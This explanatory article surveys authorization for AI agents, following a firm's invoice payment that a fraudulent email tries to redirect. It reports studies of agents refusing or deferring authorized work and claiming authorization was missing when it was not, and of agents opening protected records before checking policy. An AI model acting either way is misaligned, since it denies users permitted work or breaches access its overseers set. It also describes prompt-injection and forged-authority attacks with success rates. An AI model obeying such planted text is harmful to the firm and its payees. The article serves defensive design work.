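forbid  create_payment  if account ≠ account in supplier register
forbid  create_payment  if amount > 1,000
ask     create_payment  if register entry changed in past 30 days
allow   create_payment  if invoice = 4411 and amount = amount due
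```

The enforcement point applies the forbid rules first, then the ask rules and then the allow rules, and refuses any call that no rule covers. The third line stops the payment to the fraudster even if the model acts on the email. If the supplier really has changed banks and a colleague updated the register last week, the fifth line sends the payment to a person. The last line also prevents a second payment if the accounts system has already recorded the first.

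The result of a check depends on which rule takes precedence. *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, Amazon's guidance for its AWS cloud customers, describes a gateway that refuses by default and lets a forbid rule override any permit. Its rules can use the identity in the token, the tool's inputs and the time of day. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, approves a payment if any one policy permits it. A forgotten test policy that allowed every payment under 5,000 would then approve those payments even if they failed the register check.

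Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off in where to put the check. A check near the model can use the task and the steps so far, but a call may bypass it. Putting the check at the payment service makes it hard to bypass, but the credential may be the only information available there. Ana's firm could use both, with the harness checking that the payment belongs to her task and the payment service checking the account and amount.

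### Rules on tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a system that checks every call against rules much like those above. A rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. The conditions compare arguments with fixed values or text patterns, so software would have to look up the supplier's account number beforehand and write it into the rule.

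A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a logic solver checks whether the proposed policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy that allows nothing beyond the current one takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, so an email that tricks the model drafting the policy can't silently add a permission.

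A fraudulent email might still misdirect a payment that the policy already allows. Suppose the first draft of the policy lets the assistant pay invoice 4411 into any account, because Ana didn't name one. After reading the email, the model proposes limiting payments to the fraudster's account. The solver would accept this change automatically because it narrows the policy. The firm can prevent this by putting the registered account in the first draft.

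Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and hand-written rules reduced the ASB attack success rate to zero.

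Those tests used GPT-4o, which is an old model. On AgentDojo, attacks on agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the rules still helped a model that was already better at resisting attacks. Progent doesn't protect against misleading text in an answer, or harm that an attacker can cause using only calls the task needs.

Agent-Sentry combines normal patterns learned from past runs with fixed rules and a model that reviews unclear cases. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that it stopped 94.3% of successful injections and let 95.1% of harmless runs through.

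*TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two systems that check tool calls before they change anything. Tool-Guard blocked at least one call in 2.6% of harmless episodes, and PG-CHECKLIST did so in 24.7%. Some of those blocks were justified, for example when the agent had skipped a required confirmation. But in 101 of the harmless episodes, PG-CHECKLIST never approved an action the user had authorized, and 100 of those episodes failed. A firm should therefore test a checker on its own routine work before relying on it.

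### Tracking where a value came from

Ana's firm can compare an account number with the trusted one in its register. Many arguments, such as the text of a message or a new contact's address, have no trusted value to compare with. For these, a policy can depend on where the value came from and who may see it, which is called information-flow control.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the first model sees only Ana's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the emails but has no tools, and returns information that the program requests. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

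The fraudulent email can't add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that untrusted data can affect which existing branches the program takes but can't create new ones. The email can still supply a wrong value to a legitimate step, in Ana's case the account number.

CaMeL therefore attaches a record of sources and permitted readers to every value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that can inspect those records. A rule that accepts an account number only from the supplier register would stop the fraud, but the firm has to write it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested CaMeL without any such policies, so its results concern only the protection of the plan.

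*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both is untrusted. It also records who may read each piece, and only people allowed to read every source may read the combined data.

For a tool *f* with arguments *a*₁ to *aₙ*, the policy sets a maximum label for the decision to call the tool and for each argument. FIDES permits the call only if

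ℓ_*f* ⊑ π_*f* and ℓ_*i* ⊑ π_*i* for every argument *i*

Here ℓ is the actual label, π is the maximum and ⊑ means "no more restricted than". Ana's firm could require T for both the decision to pay and the account number. An account number taken from the email would be labelled U, so FIDES would refuse the payment.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask an isolated model a question about it. If the planning model opens the variable, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks later calls that require a trusted decision. A policy can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, since one bit has little room for an attacker's instructions.

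On AgentDojo, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks. With checks, none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES, after Costa and colleagues manually excluded cases they judged the benchmark had misclassified. But the checks made many ordinary tasks fail. The table shows completion rates with GPT-4o and no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
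|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Banking did worse partly because many of its tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow what it says, and the policy blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. Ana's request is similar, because her assistant has to act on an invoice that a supplier wrote. Costa and colleagues also say that their benchmark policies did not check tool arguments. The zero therefore doesn't establish that FIDES would catch a fraudulent account number in an otherwise legitimate payment step, and the firm would need the stricter rule above.

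Sources disagree about how much this kind of protection reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite losses of up to 30% in task completion for designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it lets the unprotected agent act freely when, in practice, it would stop to ask for approval.

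Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and rules that apply so that it can avoid actions they would block. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no human approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

Labeling data more precisely can also reduce needless blocks. FIDES normally assumes that everything in the conversation influenced the model's next call, so untrusted labels spread quickly. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and keeps only their labels. Under a policy like that of FIDES, none of 34 attack calls got through. The calls came from a sample of 120 turns by a single eight-billion-parameter model, so a larger test could still find misses.

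### Separating the proposer from the approver

Accountants have long required one person to prepare a payment and another to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the records. The planner cannot execute anything or change the gate's rules.

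Jing, an independent researcher, tested eight versions on 313 cases, including dangerous commands, disguised commands and changes made after approval. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly, but only 7.7% of the time in the full system. Much of the improvement came from a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do to the computer. With the same policy but no sandbox, the rate was 30.8%. A sandbox would help Ana's firm less, because a payment to the wrong account would use a network connection that the assistant needs for its work.

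The full system also refused 6 of the benchmark's 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). Jing calculated the main results using a model of the sandbox's behavior. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks in the real sandbox, the overall rate was similar at 7.6%, but many individual results differed, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

The tests exposed two flaws that would matter for payments. In the first version, an attacker could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the replacement. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact bytes of the file. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%.

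Using a second agent as the approver doesn't guarantee an independent check. If Ana's assistant prepares the payment and another agent checks it by reading the same fraudulent email, both may make the same mistake. The checker should receive the payment details and the register entry, but not the email. The firm also has to stop agents from approving each other's requests, a weakness Jing notes in industry proposals.

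### The Aegis test

*Auditable Agents* describes Aegis, which sits between an agent and its tools and works with 14 agent frameworks. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, checks it for signs of risk and applies configurable policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 48 of 48 |
| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | 1.2% of 500, or 6 calls |
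| Median delay | 8.3 ms |
| Delay for the slowest 1% of calls | At least 23.1 ms |

The paper credits Aegis to Yuan and colleagues (2026), and one of the paper's lead authors is named Aojie Yuan, so the evaluation may not be independent. The test also used only 48 attacks. Even if these were a random sample of real attacks, a system that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48. The attacks were curated, so the result is weaker evidence than that calculation suggests.

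A payment to the fraudster contains an ordinary amount and account number, so scanning it for suspicious text would probably find nothing. Aegis would need a rule about the supplier register to stop it. The most useful result for Ana's firm is the delay of only 8 milliseconds, which nobody would notice because a model call usually takes a second or more. False alarms would be more noticeable. If they occur independently on 1.2% of calls, they would interrupt about 7% of six-call tasks.

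### Who writes the rules

A firm can't write a policy by hand for every employee request. Silverlock suggests writing one template for each kind of task, such as paying a supplier's invoice, and reusing it each time the assistant runs that task. When Ana makes a request, the system fills in the template and removes any action that she or the assistant isn't allowed to take.

The template's author needs to know both the business and the tool. An accounts manager knows that a change of bank details needs a phone call, while a developer knows which argument holds the account number. *SPA* (2026) warns that detailed policies make a system's security depend on each hand-written rule being correct and complete. For example, if the payment tool later gains a second argument for an alternative account, the old rule won't cover it.

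Models can do some of the policy drafting. In Progent's AgentDojo test, a policy that a model drafted from the user's request and never updated cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues also tried several other models as policy writers, and the rate stayed below 5% for all of them. These results suggest that models can often work out which tools a task needs. They are weaker evidence that models can write rules that depend on a firm's private procedures, such as its approval limits.

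AWS lets customers generate rules from a plain-language description and first run them in a log-only mode, which records what the rules would have refused. The firm can see whether the rules would interrupt normal work, but they don't protect anything during the trial, so it could try them on payments that a person already reviews.

Silverlock also recommends using logs to revise templates. If many successful runs never used a permission, the owner can consider removing it. Repeated refusals may mean a rule is too strict, but an attacker can also repeat a forbidden call until it looks routine. A person should therefore review each change, which should apply only to future tasks.

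### Asking a person

Approval prompts suit decisions that a rule can't settle, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks. They work only if people read them. Like NIST's post, Silverlock warns that too many requests lead to "reflexive clicking". Kolluri and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2016 to support a similar concern. Neither reports how often people approve agents' tool calls without reading them, so the problem is plausible but its size is unknown.

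Progent's main AgentDojo result, a 1.0% attack success rate, came from a setup that simulated careless approval by automatically accepting every request for more permissions. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each added permission. Careless approval made little difference because other parts of the system had already stopped most attacks. It would matter more in a system that relied on approval alone.

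Asking people for approval less often should help them concentrate. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals across the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With o4-mini, FIDES needed an average of 36.8 approvals and Prudentia needed 19.2, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Prudentia partly achieves this by letting a person approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, one approval can cover all ten. The same shortcut would be dangerous for Ana, because approving the supplier's email as a source would also mark the fraudulent account number as trusted.

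The prompt Ana sees should show the destination account, where the account number came from and whether it matches the register, because "Pay 900 for invoice 4411?" would look correct to her even if the money were going to the fraudster. Software should fill in these details from its own records, since the model may repeat what the email claims. For larger payments, the firm can require approval from someone other than Ana.

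An approval can also go out of date. If a manager approves a payment an hour after the assistant requested it, other payments may already have used up the budget. The system has to reserve the money while it waits, or check the rules again before paying. AWS advises setting a time limit and passing unanswered requests to someone else.

### Twenty payments of 900

A limit of 1,000 per payment doesn't limit the total, because the rule checks only the current call. If an agent makes twenty payments of 900, each one passes, and the firm pays out 18,000.

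*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) separates rules that need only the current request from rules that also need a record of earlier actions. The examples below adapt both kinds to Ana's firm.

```
forbid  create_payment  if amount > 1,000
forbid  create_payment  if paid in past 24 hours + amount > 5,000
```

With both rules, the first five payments bring the total to 4,500. The sixth would raise it to 5,400, so the enforcement point refuses it.

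The second rule can still fail if two payments are checked at the same time. Suppose the firm has paid 3,600 and two agents each propose another 900. Both checks read 3,600, calculate 4,500 and allow the payment. Each check was correct when it ran, but the total reaches 5,400. The model gateway's spending limit had the same problem, and reserving the money before acting solves it here too.

Peng requires the payments to have the same result as if they had happened one at a time, in some order, with each checked immediately before it took effect. A single lock on the whole payment system would achieve this, but would make unrelated payments wait for each other. Peng's prototype, MasuGate, protects only the budget or other record that a rule depends on. In a scripted purchasing test without a language model, it prevented violations that two other policy tools allowed in the configurations tested.

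The firm also has to decide whose payments to add up. If every assistant has its own budget of 5,000, a fraudster who deceives ten of them can take up to 50,000. A firm-wide limit for each payee would prevent this, as long as the fraudster uses only one account. A daily limit of 5,000 also allows 150,000 in thirty days, so *AESP* checks daily, weekly and monthly totals. These totals include money it has reserved but not yet paid.

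Sub-agents create a similar problem if each receives a copy of the assistant's budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, deducts each sub-agent's budget from the assistant's own. An assistant that starts with 5,000 and gives a sub-agent 2,000 keeps 3,000. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent −1,000 would have raised the assistant's budget from 5,000 to 6,000. The next release fixed this.

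| Design | Does it limit the total? |
|---|---|
| Progent | No, its rules see only the current call |
| CaMeL | Only if the firm writes a policy that reads a running total |
| FIDES | Not as tested, though it could be extended to check the sequence of calls in a run |
| Single-use approvals | No, a person can still approve twenty separate payments |
| Rate limits | Indirectly, since ten payments a day of at most 1,000 cannot exceed 10,000 |
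| *AESP* | Yes, by day, week and month, unless a looser policy also matches |
| *Concordat* | Yes, for an agent and its sub-agents, if the application reports the amounts spent |
| MasuGate | Yes, including payments that arrive together |

Information is harder to limit than money because there is no obvious total to cap. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a calendar, location data and emails to infer a relationship that none of them revealed. Silverlock proposes removing permissions as a task proceeds. For example, after an agent reads a confidential contract, it could lose the ability to email anyone outside the firm for the rest of that task. The harness withholds the contract until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restriction, so the agent can't send it before the restriction takes effect. This rule would block some legitimate emails, and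 it would not stop the agent from drawing an unwanted inference and showing it to Ana.

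## Whether the model can judge what is authorized

Someone has to read a scanned letter to decide whether it proves that a supplier has changed banks, because no policy rule can settle that. Researchers disagree about whether a language model should have any say in such decisions.

### The case for keeping the model out

One argument against letting a model judge what is authorized is that the text it reads can steer its decision. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) gives another that would hold even if nobody could trick the model. A medical record describes a patient's condition, but not which nurses may read about it. An accountable person has to decide that, and a model can't find the decision in the record.

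Their system puts a gate between the assistant and the documents. The gate uses six inputs: the requester's role, the context in which that role applies, the people the requester is assigned to, and the document's permitted roles, sensitivity level and subject. A doctor can open a chart only if the chart's permitted roles include doctors and the doctor is assigned to that patient. The gate doesn't use the text of the request, so its wording can't widen access.

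Thornton and colleagues paired 24 fictional people with 105 synthetic clinic documents, which gave 2,520 access decisions. With hand-written labels, the gate got every decision right, which mostly confirms that the code works, since the labels define the right answers. They then had six models, in seven configurations, write the labels. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78–86% of documents but the right list of permitted roles for only 23–80%. As a result, the gate allowed between 9 and 64 requests that the original policy refused. When a model labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 decisions changed.

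One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, but that doesn't explain why individual models gave inconsistent answers. The experiment shows that models can't reliably infer an organization's policy from its documents, not that they would misapply a policy they could look up. A separate test used 214 cases drawn from US health-privacy rulings, without showing the models the relevant legal articles. The most accurate model matched the courts 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures the law prohibits.

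Thornton and colleagues did not test steering because they assumed that everyone acted in good faith. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *SudoBench* by adding false claims of authority to documents that ten models read. The models acted on these claims in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 forged permissions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer looks legitimate.

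### The case for using the model's judgment

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that rules strict enough to stop such attacks will block legitimate transfers. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* that access decisions depend on contextual details that nobody can list in full.

One study compared models' decisions with those of smartphone users on whether apps could use the users' location, photos or contacts. The models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of tasks. When a model and a user disagreed, the user preferred the model's choice 49% of the time on reconsidering. This is good evidence that models can apply common sense about permissions. But phone owners are entitled to decide about their own photos, whereas Ana can't set her firm's payment limits. The study also excluded apps that try to trick the model.

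A practical argument for letting a model judge is that people tire of approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may exist because most individual requests are harmless. In auto mode, a classifier judges actions after most of the user's fixed permission rules have run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites a test on deliberately ambiguous cases in which Claude Code's permission system had a false negative rate of 81%.

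### Models compared with simple filters

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could filter document search by the user's role. The model received descriptions of each role and a few worked examples, but no further training. It checked each question before the search and each answer afterwards. The documents described *Dungeons & Dragons* spells, and each character class could read only about its own spells.

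| Measure | ARBITER, best of four models | Static filter, across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 90–92% |
| F1 score, which combines missed and false blocks | 0.89 | 0.93–0.94 |

Liu and colleagues therefore correctly report in their survey that ARBITER scored below a simple static filter. The precision and recall figures for the best model imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions, compared with about 5 for the static filter. Both also rejected at least a quarter of the 128 permitted questions.

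The static filter made some errors because the search missed a document, and others because the model answered from its general knowledge of the game. A model is unlikely to know a firm's private invoices from training, so a static filter might do better on those. The test also favored lookups, because each spell's class tags determined who could read it. The models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters where the paper gives a size, so stronger ones might close the gap.

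*LLMAC* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with 98.5% accuracy for a model and 58.5% for attribute-based rules. But software computed the correct answers, so a program with the same conditions and data should be able to reproduce them all. The attribute-based rules may have scored lower only because they lacked some of those conditions.

### DeputyBench

Neither of those tests required the model to find out which rule applied. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested this with 100 office tasks. In one, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent may open the recipient's confidential bank record only if the recipient has passed verification.

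Each task comes in two versions, which the paper calls worlds. The recipient has passed verification in one and failed it in the other. The request, tools and policies are the same in both, so the agent has to look up the verification result. To pass the pair, it must complete the work in the authorized world without doing any harm, and avoid every forbidden read and action in the unauthorized one. An agent that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

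GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the 11 model configurations, passing 59.8% of pairs. Gemini 4 Neon was statistically tied with it at 59.3%, and the weakest configuration passed 10.3%. The two leaders failed in opposite ways, and the other GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 configurations followed the same patterns.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
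| Pairs passed | 59.8% | 45.1% | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Unauthorized runs with a forbidden read only | 5.7% | 9.3% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Unauthorized runs with a forbidden action | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Authorized work completed | 66.8% | 54.3% | 91.7% | 85.3% |
| Authorized requests refused or deferred | 31.8% | 45.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Pairs passed, 42 tasks that restrict reading | 72.2% | 58.7% | 10.3% | 12.7% |
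| Pairs passed, other 58 tasks | 50.9% | 35.2% | 94.8% | 83.9% |

The Gemini configurations searched widely. In about 46% of runs, they opened a protected record before or while reading the policy. They then found the deciding fact and refused the forbidden action every time, but they had already seen the record. The GPT-6.2 configurations read the policy before acting in 93% of runs. They often stopped before reaching the record that would have shown the request was authorized, so they refused legitimate work.

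Across all 11 configurations, Zhao and Lin counted 1,115 violations in unauthorized worlds. Of these, 78.3% were reads the agent made before checking whether they were allowed, and 12.4% were actions or disclosures made without enough evidence. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had enough evidence. These shares depend on the mix of tasks. In the 12 original tasks, none of which restricted reading, every violation was of the last two kinds.

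The ranking also depends on how heavily forbidden reads are counted. If Zhao and Lin had ignored reads that led to no forbidden action, Neon's score would have risen to 92.7% and Astra's to 64.8%. Ana's firm might tolerate an assistant opening a supplier's bank record too early, but probably not opening a colleague's disciplinary file.

The scores are a poor estimate of performance on everyday work, because Zhao and Lin used models' results to choose hard tasks. After seeing the scores, they swapped in five payment-fraud tasks that no model had passed. Both leading models scored 47.9% on the 16 payment-fraud tasks, which means they scored about 70% on the other 11. The benchmark also treats company records as trustworthy, so it doesn't test whether a fraudulent email could mislead the agent.

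### Telling the agent what to check

Zhao and Lin then wrote 24 new tasks and finalized them before running any model. In half of the tasks, some reading was restricted. They ran four models with and without a checklist of about sixty words, which named the policy and the conditions to confirm without indicating whether those conditions held.

| Model | Pairs passed without checklist | With checklist |
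|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% |

*Results on the 12 tasks that restrict reading.*

On these tasks, the models could find the facts and apply the rule once they knew what to check. Without the checklist, they often recognized that a record was restricted only after opening it. On the 12 tasks without restricted reading, all four models passed every pair with or without the checklist.

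The evidence is limited, since only Doubao's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Whoever wrote each checklist also had to know which conditions applied, and Zhao and Lin did not test a general instruction such as "check authorization first". They also did not show that a checklist fixes excessive refusals, because no model explicitly refused authorized work in this experiment.

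The result partly supports both sides. It shows that models can make checks that require searching several records. But anyone who can name the checks in advance can often write them as rules for a gate, which would apply even if the model did not follow them.

### What a gate can and can't fix

A gate could block access to the bank record until verification succeeds, which would prevent the Gemini configurations' main failure. It couldn't stop GPT-6.2 from refusing legitimate work, because it can only block calls that the model makes.

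Siu and colleagues measured this limit using 135 pairs of cases that differed in only one authorization detail, such as the user's permissions or the verified author of a document. When the prompt left out these details, the ten models handled 5.8% of pairs correctly, which reflects chance because the two cases in each pair looked the same. Adding the details raised the share to 49%. A simulated gate that blocked every unauthorized call raised it only to 63%, because the models still failed to complete 37% of authorized requests.

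In 22% of 500 of these failures reviewed, the model refused because it considered the material sensitive, such as HR data, without referring to permissions. In another 12%, it claimed that an authorization was missing when the system had not indicated this. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and some failures came from a five-turn limit, so newer agents may complete more of the work.

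### Sorting the checks for invoice 4411

For Ana's request, a gate can make any check that compares recorded values. Other checks require someone to read and interpret a document first.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| May Ana pay an invoice of this size? | Gate, using her role and the amount due |
| Has the firm already paid it? | Gate, using the accounts system |
| Does the account number match the register? | Gate |
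| Has the supplier passed verification? | Gate, if the register records the result |
| Does this letter prove that the supplier changed banks? | A person, with a model gathering the evidence |
| Does the contract let the firm withhold payment during a dispute? | A person or model that has read the contract |
| Did a customer's consent cover this use of their data? | Gate if the firm recorded its scope and expiry, otherwise a reader |

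Once somebody records the answer to a question, the gate can answer it instead of a reader. For example, after a colleague confirms a supplier's new account and updates the register, the gate can check every later payment against that entry. This weakens the claim that fixed rules can't capture context, since the missing context is sometimes a field nobody has filled in.

Even a simple check depends on knowing which record the request refers to. Ana gave an invoice number, but "pay the usual supplier" could match several companies. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) recommends removing matches the user isn't allowed to see and asking the user to choose if several remain. In a synthetic test with 21 questions, an agent with these and other checks never violated policy, while an agent that ran its queries directly did so seven times. Both agents received the same interpretation of each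 question, so the test did not measure how often a model would misunderstand one.

The two sides disagree less about system design than you would expect from their arguments. Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgment as one layer alongside technical enforcement. Thornton and colleagues suggest letting a model draft descriptions of documents while an accountable person approves the access rules, though they haven't tested this.

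Ana's firm could let the model object to a payment but never authorize one:

payment proceeds = gate permits it **and** model does not object

The fraudulent email could then lead the model to hold up a payment, but the gate would still reject the wrong account. The model might also delay legitimate payments. If GPT-6.2 Astra objected to them as often as it refused authorized work in DeputyBench's 100 hard tasks, a person would have to review nearly a third. The rate on routine invoices could be much lower, since the same model completed all the authorized work in the 24 newer tasks. The firm could estimate this rate by running the model on past payments before letting it stop new ones.

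## What a log record must contain

A month after the firm pays invoice 4411, an auditor may ask whether the payment followed the rules. The auditor can use only what the software logged at the time, so the firm has to choose which fields to log before it knows what an auditor will ask.

### Five questions an auditor asks

*Auditable Agents* starts with the verdict an auditor should be able to reach and works back to the evidence. It writes the verdict as

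*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

A log record must contain the action (*s*), its context (*c*), a verdict of "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy (*ν*), the chain of people and programs responsible (*r*), and the protection on the record (*σ*).

| Question | Dimension of auditability | For invoice 4411 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The firm paid 900 into a particular account |
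| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | A gate refused one attempt, and a manager approved the next |
| Did it comply? | Policy checkability | The payment matched the policy in force that morning |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Ana asked, the assistant proposed, her manager approved |
| Can the evidence be trusted? | Evidence integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since |

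The first four answers depend on what each entry contains, while the last depends on techniques such as hash chains and on records that other parties keep.

The paper measures action recoverability with two numbers, coverage and fidelity, because a log can list every action and still be nearly useless. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that those entries contain. If a log lists all eight of an assistant's actions but records only one of the five necessary fields for each, the tool's name, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 20%.

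### How a missing approver makes a rule uncheckable

If a firm forbids employees from approving payments they requested, an auditor needs the names of each payment's requester and approver to check that rule. If the approval screen logs only "approved: yes", the auditor can't tell whether any employee approved their own payment.

*Auditable Agents* therefore allows three results when someone checks a rule against a log: comply, violate and undecidable. Let *F* be the fields the rule needs, and let *F̂ᵢ* be the fields the log preserves about step *i*. The rule is decidable only if

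*F* ⊆ ⋃ *F̂ᵢ*, over every step *i* that bears on the rule

If the approver's name is missing from all of those steps, the condition fails, however many entries the log has.

The proof assumes that a verdict always needs every field, which is slightly too strict. If the same rule also capped payments at 1,000, the auditor could tell that a payment of 2,000 broke it without knowing who approved it. But without the approver's name, the auditor can't clear any payment that needed approval. Adding the field next month won't help with this month's payments unless the name is recorded somewhere else.

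The result covers only rules that software can check.

Agent logs often omit approvals. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs did not show that someone had approved the risky steps.

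### The record of Ana's payment

In the run below, the model first treats the fraudulent email as genuine, and the payment gate blocks the payment. The model then tries again with the account in the supplier register. A colleague edited that entry 12 days earlier, so the policy routes the second attempt to Ana's manager.

Every entry also includes the run's identifier, Ana's user ID and the assistant's version. The user ID makes every entry personal data about Ana, and the last column lists what else may be personal.

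| No. | Time | Where | What the entry records | Other personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Assistant | Ana's exact request | Her words |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | Model endpoint | Model name and version, settings, tools offered, texts in the prompt, output | Anything in the prompt or output |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Vector store | The query. Invoice 4411, contract 88, email 5120: permitted for accounts staff. Staff note 207: refused | The query, the email's sender, the fact that a note exists |
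| 4 | 09:14:07 | Accounts system | Read invoice 4411, amount due 900. Permitted by rule 1 of policy 38 | Supplier details, if the supplier is one person |
| 5 | 09:14:12 | Payment gate | Pay 900 to account 7702, taken from email 5120. Refused by rule 3 of policy 38, since the register has 3141 | Account number, if it belongs to a person |
| 6 | 09:14:16 | Payment gate | New attempt after entry 5. Pay 900 to account 3141, taken from the register. Held by rule 5 of policy 38 | Same as entry 5 |
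| 7 | 09:31:40 | Approval screen | The manager's user ID, the details shown, approval for one payment | The manager's identity |
| 8 | 09:31:41 | Payment service | Rules checked again and passed. First use of the approval in entry 7. Paid, with the bank's reference | Same as entry 5 |
| 9 | 09:31:45 | Assistant | The answer Ana saw | Anything in the answer |

*Account numbers are shortened. Each later model call would add another entry like number 2.*

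The harness creates the run identifier when Ana presses Enter and sends it with every call, so that the store, the gate and the payment service can write it in their own logs. The bank has its own numbering, so entry 8 also keeps the bank's reference. The run identifier alone doesn't show which approval covered which payment, so entries also cite each other, as entry 8 cites entry 7.

A log entry that cites "policy 38" is useful only if the firm keeps the text of that policy. The firm also needs to keep the invoice, and because somebody could edit it later, the entry should include the invoice's version number or a fingerprint of its contents. The gate must also log the facts it relied on, such as the account number in the register at 09:14. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, recommends recording the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and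 any required approval.

Entry 5 gives the source of the account number, which requires a harness that tracks where values come from, as FIDES does. A simpler harness could only list the texts in the prompt, and an investigator would have to search them for the number. Entry 3 depends on when the store filters results. A store that filters during the search never returns the staff note, so its entry would record the filter it applied.

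Storing prompts in full is wasteful because each model call repeats the conversation so far. If each of 20 calls adds one page, the calls contain 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 pages, of which only 20 are new. The log can store each page once and list the pages that went into each call.

The model may not have seen the whole conversation, because many harnesses replace older parts with a summary when a conversation grows too long. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If Ana had written "don't pay if there is a dispute", the summary might drop that condition, so the log needs to include both the summary and the original messages.

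Log entries can stay small if they point to long texts stored elsewhere. Entries in Shah and Kathrotia's prototype averaged 524 bytes.

### Refused calls, retries and reads

A log of completed actions would show only that Ana's firm paid the right supplier. The refusal in entry 5 is the only sign that a fraudulent email reached the assistant, and from it the firm knows to look for the same email in other employees' runs.

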